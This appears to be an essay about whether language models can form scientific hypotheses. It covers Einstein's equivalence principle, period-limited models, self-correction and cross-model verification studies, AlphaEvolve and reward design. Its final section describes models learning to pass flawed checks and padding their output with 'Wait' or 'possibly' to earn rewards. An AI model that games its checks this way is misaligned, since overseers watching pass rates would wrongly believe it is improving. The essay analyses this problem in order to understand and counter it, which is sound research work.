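The finished theory took another eight years. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had a list of requirements for it, such as the equivalence principle and agreement with Newton's law wherever gravity is weak. They also had nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they mistakenly thought the equations conflicted with Newton's law. Einstein published the correct equations in November 1915.

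Zahavy argues that induction can't explain how Einstein arrived at general relativity, because Newton's theory already matched almost all observations. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little error to reduce, and would probably have explained the drift with Vulcan too. Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun came years after Einstein's theory.

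This is a good argument against the view that discovery is only data compression. But Einstein did have a surprising fact to explain, in Peirce's sense. Newton's physics has two kinds of mass. Inertial mass, mᵢ, measures how hard an object is to accelerate, and gravitational mass, m_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. An object near the ground falls with an acceleration a given by

mᵢ a = m_g g,

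where g is the strength of gravity, so all objects fall at the same rate only if the two masses are always in the same proportion. Experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory gave no reason for it. If gravity and acceleration are the same thing, it is a matter of course. A system that only reduced prediction errors would ignore the coincidence, since Newton's theory predicts falling objects perfectly well once someone assumes it. One that looked for explanations would have somewhere to start.

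A language model can also write about planets without learning from errors about planets, because its training errors concern text. Zahavy thinks a model could search the physics literature for contradictions, as it searches code for bugs, and find that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He rightly says that finding a contradiction is different from fixing it, but the contradiction is still a signal in the texts that something was wrong.

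His other premise is that axioms cannot be deduced, because deduction starts from them. This is right, but he uses "deduction" very broadly. He counts proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism as deduction, though he expects models to struggle to think of it. Nothing in Maxwell's equations guarantees that gravity works in a similar way, so the proposal is a guess by analogy, which most people would call a hypothesis.

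Even if both premises are true, they show only that Einstein used abduction. To conclude that a language model couldn't do the same, Zahavy also needs to show that this abduction requires something models lack, which he suggests is bodily experience.

### Whether a thought experiment needs a body

Following Magnani, Zahavy calls Einstein's method manipulative abduction, or thinking by doing. Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. On this account, he compared the imagined sensation of acceleration with the remembered sensation of weight, found them the same, and inferred that they had the same cause. A model trained on text cannot make this comparison because it has no sensations.

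But anyone can make the comparison on paper, even a student who has never been in a lift. If the physicist in the lift releases an object at height h, the floor reaches it after √(2h/a), where a is now the lift's acceleration. On Earth, the object reaches the floor after √(2h/g), provided that its inertial and gravitational masses are equal. The times match when a = g, whatever the object weighs.

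Einstein then took a bolder step and extended the principle from falling objects to everything else, including light. A beam crossing the accelerating lift should appear to bend, because the floor rises while the light crosses, so gravity should bend light as well. No sensation could have suggested this, because in a lift three metres wide with an acceleration of g, light crosses in a hundred-millionth of a second and drops by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton.

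Imagining the lift may well have helped Einstein, but his biography can't show that discovering the equivalence principle requires a body. Having a body isn't enough either, since billions of people have felt their own weight without thinking of the principle. Zahavy also weakens the requirement when he widens manipulative abduction to include other strong intuitions, such as Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in the central place of the Sun, because Kepler presumably learned his Neoplatonism from books.

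As a remedy, he proposes an interactive world model, a network that generates an environment and lets an agent act in it. A video generator such as Google's Veo shows an apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in its training footage. Google's Genie also responds to actions, so an agent could eventually do the equivalent of cutting the lift's cable and watching what happens. This would probably help with hypotheses about how objects behave, but it is less clear how it would have produced the equivalence principle. A simulator that learned from ordinary footage wouldn't show light dropping by less than a proton's width, and one programmed with Newton's laws would only reproduce what those laws predict. The agent would still have to guess that the resemblance between the lift and gravity is more than a coincidence.

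### "Structurally incapable"

Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump, which is a much stronger claim than that they haven't made it. Some of his evidence is about particular systems, such as models that struggle with arithmetic and automated research systems like Sakana's AI Scientist, which he says only recombines existing concepts. He also relies on work by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong. But in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that the team asked only whether any such models had made the leap from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they are capable of it.

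An argument that a model's structure keeps it from reaching the equivalence principle also has to rule out reaching it by repeated sampling. A language model gives every token some probability, so it could in theory write the principle down. Suppose a model with the knowledge of 1907 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so on each attempt. After 10,000 attempts, the chance that it had done so at least once would be about 63%. The system would then need a way to pick that proposal out from thousands of bad ones. Zahavy grants that models can derive consequences, so the system could work out what each proposal implies for Mercury's orbit and compare that with observations. The hypothesis that an unseen planet, Vulcan, disturbs the orbit would also pass this check, but astronomers can test it by looking for the planet.

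Such a search might take far too long to be practical, given that Einstein needed eight years to develop a single proposal. The true success rate might be one in 10³⁰. Either would be a good reason to expect failure, but better models could speed up the search and raise the success rate.

A narrower version of the thesis avoids some of these problems. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that models can perform ordinary abduction, which means picking the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. He denies only that they can perform manipulative abduction, which means inventing a cause for which no template exists in language. His January paper already suggests this narrower view in its description of the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five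 pairs of coloured grids. He says that solving one takes an abductive leap, so by his account a model that solves one has made such a leap.

General relativity is a fair test of the narrower claim but a poor standard for abduction in general. Adams and Leverrier's prediction of Neptune would not meet that standard, and neither would the work of nearly every other scientist. The standard also compares what a model can do today with an exceptional physicist's best idea, which he reached after years of work, help from a mathematician and several published mistakes.

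### Models that stop at 1900 or 1930

A more direct test is to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested doing this for general relativity, with a cutoff of 1911. Several teams have since tried versions of this test. Zhang Jiaxin of China's *Science and Technology Daily* summarises a *Nature* report on their results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?", 张, 2026).

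The choice of date matters because Einstein put the equivalence principle in his 1907 review, and a model trained on texts up to 1911 could have read it there. Hassabis's test would then mostly measure whether the model can do the derivation, which Zahavy already expects models to manage.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose 1900 as the cutoff for his model, Machina Mirabilis. He gave it the thought experiment with the lift and descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 hypothesis that light comes in quanta. Most of its attempts failed. Zhang reports that it usually imitated the phrasing of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

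The remark about pulses is a partial hit at best. Einstein's hypothesis gives the energy of each quantum, which is hf for light of frequency f, where h is a constant. An electron that needs energy W to escape from the metal should therefore leave with at most

E = hf − W,

and physicists could measure whether it did. "Independent pulses" implies nothing about how the electrons' energy depends on the colour of the light. The people who noticed the phrase also knew the right answer, and a model that often writes about pulses will sometimes do so in the right place. Asking it about sound or heat as well would show whether the photoelectric effect had anything to do with it. In fairness to the model, Max Planck introduced h only at the end of 1900, so Einstein had a clue that the model lacked.

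The failures are hard to interpret because the models are weak. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes one of Hla's models, which has 3.29 billion parameters and can take in 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, at a time. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* describes it as the largest model of its kind that the team knows of, but its 260 billion tokens of training text are less than a tenth of Dolma, an open collection of modern text. The team planned to follow it with a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

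Successes are hard to interpret too, because later knowledge leaks into the training data. The 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, and Zhang mentions wrongly dated documents and errors in digitisation. Hla's standard base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained another without it. Teaching a model to hold a conversation adds another risk, because modern chat transcripts contain modern knowledge. The talkie team instead used questions and answers extracted from old reference works, as Willison (2026) notes in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*.

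Two other approaches use modern models but change the problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms, so that a model has to find the solution without cues from the vocabulary. A model might still recognise a famous idea from the reworded puzzle. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes an attempt by ARIA, a British research agency, to find out whether AI systems with ample computing power can infer new rules or only simple variations on what they have seen. Because the universes are invented, models can't have learned their rules from textbooks, so researchers can use the strongest models available.

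### Hypotheses for working scientists

Most scientific hypotheses are much less ambitious than Einstein's. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these more ordinary hypotheses. They took puzzles from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and had language models propose hypotheses. They then invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to judge the hypotheses that came from their own papers. The 6,749 who took part rated how novel, feasible and probable the hypotheses were, and how willing they would be to pursue them.

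Models that answer without a reasoning trace tended to converge on similar hypotheses. Reasoning models produced more varied ideas, with a diversity indistinguishable from that of the human authors. This suggests that a lack of variety isn't a permanent feature of language models. The ideas may still be wrong, since the scientists gave opinions and didn't run the experiments. The models were also given the puzzle, whereas a large part of what Einstein did with the two kinds of mass was to notice that something needed explaining.

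Every model proposed null hypotheses far less often than people did. A null hypothesis here is a substantive claim that an expected effect is absent. Suppose patients who take a vitamin recover faster at one hospital. A model might suggest several ways the vitamin could speed up healing, whereas a sceptical doctor might suggest that the vitamin does nothing and that the hospital's patients are younger.

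Published science has moved in the same direction. Across 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, Bao and colleagues found that the share without a null statement rose after the release of ChatGPT, though the timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause. Papers probably also understate how often scientists consider a null, because journals prefer positive results and researchers leave many negative ones unpublished. The models' habit resembles the over-abduction that Floridi and colleagues describe. When a result is due to chance or a mistake, a model that lists only positive explanations will miss the right one, however many it lists.

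The ratings also show why a revolutionary hypothesis might do badly in a study like this one. The scientists preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any idea from a model, however highly they rated it. A physicist in 1907 might well have rated the equivalence principle as novel and improbable. Language models were no better as judges, since they gave most ideas similar, fairly high scores and strongly favoured machine-written hypotheses for novelty. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the experts' preferences beat the best of these judges by up to 27%, and agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another. It would be useful for sorting ordinary ideas, but it has presumably learned the experts' preference for the familiar.

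### A counterexample is not an explanation

Mathematics provides much clearer evidence of originality. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the 1939 Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as

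F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. It equals 1 everywhere for F, and another polynomial map, G(u, v) = (u − v², v), reverses F exactly. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. To confirm a counterexample, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output, because no map can then recover the input. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this counterexample is extremely quick to check, and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

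Mathematicians had looked for such a map for decades, so the model can't have copied it from its training text. This refutes the claim that models can only return what people have already written, but it doesn't show that the ideas behind the map were new. Mullainathan makes this distinction about the Erdős result. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers it a real conceptual advance and thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions, but that it still combined ideas from the existing literature and didn't make a leap like Einstein's. Adams and Leverrier also combined existing ideas, and their hypothesis was creative by ordinary standards.

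Zahavy could accept all of this. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that variations in mathematics stay within fixed axioms, whereas Einstein had to invent new ones. The Jacobian result is strong evidence that a model can help produce something original without a body. But a counterexample in algebra doesn't change the axioms, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could have produced the equivalence principle.

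The counterexample is also weak evidence of abduction. The map disproves a general statement, but it doesn't explain an observation the way a weak battery explains a slow engine, or the equivalence principle explains why all objects fall alike. Whoever searched for it may have used abduction, for example by noticing that a family of maps kept failing and guessing the reason. But the finished counterexample doesn't include any such guess, and a calculation proves it correct.

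A fast check also makes the search easier, because a system can try thousands of maps and discard every one that fails. Checking a physical hypothesis may take far longer, and a failure may settle less. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, and when they didn't find it, they still couldn't explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

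## What a feedback loop is, and whether a model can supply its own

A system that searches for a counterexample in algebra can use each failure to decide what to try next, because a short calculation exposes the failure. This is a feedback loop: the result of a check on a hypothesis returns to whatever proposed it and changes what it proposes or accepts next. Written as an algorithm, a loop has five steps:

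1. Propose a hypothesis that would explain the evidence.
2. Derive a prediction from it.
3. Check the prediction.
4. Return the result to the proposer.
5. Revise the hypothesis and go back to step 2, or stop because it has passed or the budget has run out.

For the car that won't start, a model might propose that the battery is weak and predict that the voltage will drop sharply when someone turns the key. A mechanic measures the voltage, finds that it barely drops, and types in the reading. The model then rejects the battery explanation and suggests a fuel fault. The mechanic is the verifier here, but a program, a proof checker, another model or the same model can also do that job.

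Without step 4 there is no loop. A system that writes a thousand guesses and discards those that fail is a filter, and its later guesses are no better than its earlier ones.

How much the proposer can learn depends on what the feedback contains. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 infer hidden rules from examples. Suppose a rule turns the list (2, 5, 9) into 2, (1, 4, 3) into 1, and (7, 3, 8) into 7. "Take the smallest item" fits the first two lists but gives 3 for the last. If the model is told only that its rule failed, it can eliminate only that rule. Qiu and colleagues' system also returned the failed example with its expected and actual outputs, here 7 and 3. This eliminates every rule that doesn't turn (7, 3, 8) into 7, and makes "take the first item" fairly easy to see.

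How long the feedback lasts also matters. The failed example went into the prompt, so it affected only the next attempts at that problem. In reinforcement learning, the result becomes a reward, which changes the parameters and therefore every later answer. A reward is usually a single number, so it gives little detail about any one mistake, but its effect lasts unless further training undoes it.

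### What a check is worth

Suppose a model proposes 100 hypotheses, of which 5 are true, and a check passes 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. On average it passes 4.5 true hypotheses and 9.5 false ones, so only 4.5/14, or about 32%, of those that pass are true. If the model instead keeps proposing hypotheses until one passes, it needs about seven attempts on average, and the one that passes still has only about a 32% chance of being true.

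A second check with the same error rates can help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes:

| | True | False | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Passed one check | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| Also passed a second check with independent errors | 4.05 | 0.95 | 81% |
| Also passed a second check that repeats the first one's errors | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |

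Most real checks fall between the last two rows. If the second check passes half of the false hypotheses that got through the first, the share rises to 46%.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same quantity to measure language models as verifiers. They define

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct),

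which is 27 percentage points for the first check above. When they let models try again until a verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times, the real improvement tracked this figure closely.

Much of a feedback loop's value comes from information the proposer didn't have, or from a check that makes different errors from the proposer's. The information can come from a calculation as well as from a new fact about the world. Someone who guesses that 391 is 17 × 23 can check by multiplying, and a slip in the multiplication would have little to do with whatever led to the guess. A model can check its own proposal in this way when the check is a different and easier calculation from the one behind the proposal. If the model just answers the same question again, it will probably repeat its mistake.

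### Asking a model to check itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result, which is now dated. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again, with no outside help. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options on that test often sounded relevant enough that the model switched to them from a correct answer.

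Earlier researchers had reported improvements, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4's score on the arithmetic problems rose to 97.5%, because the loop ended as soon as an answer was right and the model couldn't then change it to a wrong one. Without the correct answers, the models could still revise their work but couldn't tell when they should.

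Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for when a second pass pays. If a model starts with accuracy A, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − A) r − A s.

One small reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, started at about 67% on a test of causal inference. It corrected 40% of its errors and changed 3.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones, for a gain of 11 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 95% would lose about a point, because it would have few errors to correct and many correct answers to get wrong. GPT-4 was in roughly this position on the arithmetic problems.

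Zhang tested 29 open models on up to three tasks each, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. It did the most harm on yes-or-no questions about a short passage, where 20 of 28 models got worse. Instructions that pushed models harder to change their answers mostly led them to replace more correct answers with wrong ones. The largest gain on arithmetic, from 17.4% to 43.0% for a small Llama model, is somewhat suspect because such a low first score may mean that the initial prompt suited the model poorly. Huang and colleagues had already identified poor initial prompts as a source of false improvements.

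Results from June 2026 are more favourable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and found that self-correction raised the pooled score on every benchmark. The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which a model must choose which variables are true so that a logical formula is true. For example, "(A or not B) and (B or C)" is true if A and B are both true. Finding a suitable choice can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. On these problems, Haiku's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, with no correct answers changed to wrong ones, and Gemini's rose from 97% to 100%.

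On a second pass through a multiple-choice set of hard reasoning problems, Haiku corrected 12.75% of all its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it is to verify answers to various kinds of problem, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain. A second pass rarely helped with problems like recommending a film.

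A model that rereads Alice's message about Bob on the kitchen floor is closer to the film recommendation than to the formula. It can catch a contradiction, such as an explanation that needs wet shoes when the message says they were dry. But rereading can't settle whether Bob slipped or fainted if the message doesn't contain enough information to tell. Some of the gains that Stav and colleagues measured may also come mainly from having a second attempt, rather than from the criticism. Huang and colleagues had found that a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%, compared with 83.0% for a debate that used nine responses. Stav and colleagues didn't make this kind of comparison.

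### Errors a model can see and errors it can't

A model that fails to correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to spot it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by showing models the same error in two places. In one version the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same sentence appeared as the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

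1 − (accuracy when the error appears as the model's own) / (accuracy when it appears as the user's).

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, since ordinary example answers almost never show the writer noticing a mistake, whereas text written by reasoning models does so frequently. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also from 2025, reports, however, that even models without reasoning training can recover from errors inserted into their working.

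However, inserted errors may be unusually easy to detect. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So "Wait" can prompt a model to use information it already has, but the model apparently still misses most of its natural errors when they are attributed to someone else. For those errors, having the same model check again is close to the case in the last row of the table.

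Reasoning models already get much of the benefit of self-checking. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. When these reasoning models judged their own finished answers, the verifier gain was minimal. This may be because they had already checked their work while answering, which left little to find in another round. Such phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but the pattern fits the smaller improvements that Stav and colleagues found for Gemini.

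None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Those models would probably start from higher accuracy, so by Zhang's formula they would have less to gain from a second pass unless they also changed very few correct answers to wrong ones.

### Asking another model

If a model repeats its own errors when it checks its work, the obvious remedy is to have a different model check it. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine tasks and found that checking across model families generally helped most and self-checking least. The more similar two models' answers were, the less one gained from the other's check. Stronger models were better at checking models from other families but worse at checking themselves.

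*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports the same problem in questions about medical images. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation and with the authorship hidden. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. Since the authorship was hidden, a bias toward answers labeled as its own can't explain this. Presumably, whatever led the model to produce the answer also led it to accept it.

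Different models are still far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined four-option questions that two models had both answered wrong. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but pairs of the 71 models on one leaderboard agreed about 60% of the time. Some of this excess is expected, because some wrong options are tempting to models and people alike. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

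Capable models also make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that weak models tend to contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect. A strong model that misses a case early on may reason consistently from there to a wrong answer, and verifiers pass such answers more often. The 10% in the arithmetic above therefore varies with the model that generates the hypotheses.

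*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models doesn't show whether both are right or both have made the same error. The paper tested reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their text. At matched acceptance rates, this reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The errors were at least as correlated as before, so the improvement came from greater accuracy.

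### Checks outside the model

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed leaving the checking to other software. In their design, a language model suggests a plan, outside critics examine it, and the model tries again using their objections. They argued that this was needed because only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out without errors and reached the goal. They also argued that models cannot verify their own plans, but that claim is too strong, since newer models check satisfiability problems well.

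The design doesn't depend on that claim. Its main advantage is that a suitable critic can be sound, meaning that it never passes a bad plan. In the arithmetic above, a check that passes 90% of true hypotheses and no false ones leaves 4.5 hypotheses, and all of them are true however poor the proposer is. But the system can't find a plan that the model never suggests. If all the candidates are wrong, a sound check rejects them all, which leaves the problem unsolved but is much better than picking the best of a bad lot.

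A critic is sound only relative to the information it has. A program that checks a delivery plan needs a description of the roads, and if the description doesn't show that a bridge is closed, the program will approve a route across it until somebody finds out about the closure and updates the description.

Qiu and colleagues show how much an outside check can add even without new evidence. Their system prompted GPT-4 for rules, used a program to apply each rule to the examples, kept the rule that fitted the most examples, and gave the model the examples that rule got wrong. In one task, the model had to work out a small artificial language from 14 translated phrases and then translate new ones. They counted a problem as solved only if the model translated every new phrase correctly.

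| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 translates directly, with no stated rule | 0% |
| One set of rules, applied by a program | 46% |
| Best of five sets of rules | 70% |
| One set of rules, revised for up to three rounds | 95% |
| Best of five in each of up to three rounds | 85% |

Filtering alone accounts for the rise from 46% to 70%, and returning the failed examples accounts for the rise from 46% to 95%. Feedback helped more than extra guesses, at least on this task. On a task with small coloured grids, hardly anything helped, and the best loop solved 14.6% of the problems, compared with 13.8% without a loop.

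When GPT-4 applied the rules itself in place of the program, the score on the artificial language fell to nearly zero. The model could propose a correct rule and then fail to work out what it implied. Zahavy expects the reverse, with models handling the derivations and people supplying the hypotheses. GPT-4 is an old model and Zahavy has newer ones in mind, but the result shows that a model can be strong in either ability and weak in the other.

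Sometimes a model's own judgement is good enough to rank hypotheses. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, gave models pairs of numbers such as (−10, −213), (9, 167) and (4, 67) and asked for the function behind them, which is 20x − 13. Each model proposed five functions. Ranking these by the model's stated confidence clearly improved its later predictions over giving it the examples alone. The same approach mostly failed to improve translation into and out of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. This may be because a linear function is easy to test on three pairs of numbers, while a guess about Kalamang grammar is much harder to judge without knowing the language.

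### AlphaEvolve and machine-checked proofs

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, runs the loop on a much larger scale. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs that improves by a process like natural selection. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. The language model then alters some of the better programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the system compiles the new programs, scores and ranks them, and adds only the top correct ones to its database. It also keeps some variety among the programs so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach.

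The model needn't learn anything between rounds, because the database keeps the programs that did well and the next prompt includes them. The score is also more informative than a pass or a failure, since it can show that a program is better than its parent even if it still isn't good enough.

Whether this is abduction depends on the problem. A program that reproduces some puzzling data is a candidate explanation of the data, while one that packs circles more tightly solves a problem without explaining anything.

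Proof checkers give the strictest feedback. Lean, the one most mathematicians use, accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so something had to separate the roughly 9% on which it made publishable progress from the rest. According to the Xena Project's November 2026 post *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

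Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Such errors are easy to miss in fluent mathematical prose, but Lean would reject a proof that depended on one. Readers still have to find them in the papers without proof code, and the three withdrawals are little evidence of how many remain.

Even when a proof is machine-checked, people still have to verify that the formal statement means what the paper says it means. A proof checker can confirm that a physicist's hypothesis implies a certain orbit for Mercury, but someone has to observe Mercury to find out whether it follows that orbit.

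### Putting the check into training

Developers can also use a check to change the model itself. In their survey of abduction, Salimi and colleagues suggested rewarding models for the qualities of a good explanation as well as for correct answers. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, then tried it. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question, here four, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. The score for each answer is

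R = (r_cor + r_cov + r_dir) / 3.

A program checks the final answer and sets r_cor to 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A second language model reads the reasoning trace and scores the other two terms. Coverage, r_cov, is the share of the details in the evidence that the trace explicitly connects to its explanation. Directionality, r_dir, is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to the explanation, 0 if it starts from the explanation, and 0.5 if it does some of each.

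In one of the paper's examples, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling. Either he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on correctness generated an explanation in which he saw the star reflected in the water. The model trained on the full reward selected the penny, and its output gave the reason that Brad was looking into the fountain and not at the sky.

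The extra terms help when all four answers are correct. A reward for correctness alone then gives them equal scores, so the model learns nothing from comparing them, whereas coverage can still distinguish a careful answer from a lucky one. But the formula gives 2/3 to a wrong answer with perfect coverage and direction, and only 1/3 to a correct answer that ignores the evidence and reasons backwards, so training sometimes favours the wrong answer.

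Salimi and colleagues trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,920 examples and tested them on 11 tasks not used in training. All four improved on every task. The average gain was 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over models trained with rewards only for correct answers.

The largest gain, 30.8 points, was on the MuSR murder mysteries, where a version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 26.4% to 57.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the original model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and training may have fixed that more than it improved the model's reasoning. Without the mysteries, the average gain over the original models falls to about 5.4 points. The 2.7-point advantage over the simpler reward hardly changes, and it better measures what the two extra terms contribute.

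Training two of the models to imitate written reasoning for the same questions lowered their average score by about 0.4 points, whereas rewarding correct answers raised it by 5.9 points for one and 3.8 for the other. Reinforcement learning on general reasoning problems lowered both scores slightly, so rewards alone don't explain the gain, and the kind of problem mattered too. But the models also improved on control tasks that have little to do with explanation, such as tracking where people had left objects, which means at least part of what they learned was more general than abduction.

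### Whether evaluation becomes part of the model

After this training, the model considers more alternatives and rules more of them out without the judging model scoring its traces. In the DeepSeek version, the average number of explicit eliminations per trace rose from 0.79 to 1.29, though eliminations weren't among the reward criteria. The model now seems to do some of the evaluating that the judge used to do.

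*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) disputes this description of such training. It argues that fine-tuning a model on planning problems only turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory, so a better score doesn't show that the model plans. The objection is reasonable if the new problems closely resemble those used in training, but weaker if the skill transfers to different ones. Here it transferred from short logic and cause-and-effect problems to medical questions and faulty code, although scores on those rose by only a few points.

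The traces are weaker evidence than the scores. A language model counted the eliminations, and Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that training and measurement relied on similar judgements, which could make the result partly circular. They used a different model for the measurements, and programs could check most of the final answers, so any circularity doesn't threaten the gains in accuracy.

Training also can't give a model new evidence, such as the voltage of a particular battery today, though it can teach the model how to weigh a voltage reading. So selection can become part of the model, but a test that needs new evidence has to get it from outside. The model can still learn when to output a request for such a test.

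The *CEDAR-GRPO* reward may even discourage testing. Its instructions to the judge call it a "core logical flaw" to assume an explanation and then check whether it predicts the observations. But that is step 2 of the loop, and it follows Peirce's formulation: if A were true, C would be a matter of course. The model still reasons this way after training. In the fountain example, it reasons that if Brad had wished on a star, he would have been looking up.

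### Learning to pass the check

A loop improves whatever its check measures. In the example of the 100 hypotheses, the proposer might learn from feedback which false hypotheses tend to pass. If half of its false hypotheses then pass, up from 10%, the check passes 4.5 true hypotheses and 47.5 false ones, and the share of passing hypotheses that are true falls from 32% to 9%. The pass rate rises from 14% to 52%, so anyone watching only that rate would conclude that the system was improving.

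This can happen without anything like an intention to cheat, because a false hypothesis that passes earns the same reward as a true one. Salimi and colleagues chose their reward partly with this in mind. They decided against rewarding a model for changing its mind or expressing uncertainty, because it could earn those rewards by writing "Wait, that's wrong" and "possibly" more often, without reasoning any better. Coverage is harder to fake, but a model could presumably still learn to mention every detail and connect each one loosely to the explanation it favours.

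Simple mistakes in a check can do damage too. A program that compares answers to mathematics problems may fail to recognise that two ways of writing a fraction are equal. Sampling more answers doesn't average such errors away, because the model tends to write all of its answers in the same style. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this for a small Qwen model that wrote eight answers to each question. The correlation ρ between the checker's errors within a group was 0.53. The effective number of independent answers is

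k / (1 + (k − 1) ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7,

so as evidence about the checker's errors, eight answers were worth fewer than two. The correlation was highest for fractions, square roots and other answers with a complicated structure, and close to zero where the checker only had to tidy up units or degree signs.

A check can also work exactly as written but measure the wrong thing. AlphaEvolve's users have to express what they want as a score, and they often discover a missing requirement only when the system returns a program that scores well but isn't useful. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The person who notices that a high-scoring program is worthless and works out which requirement was missing does much of the reasoning.

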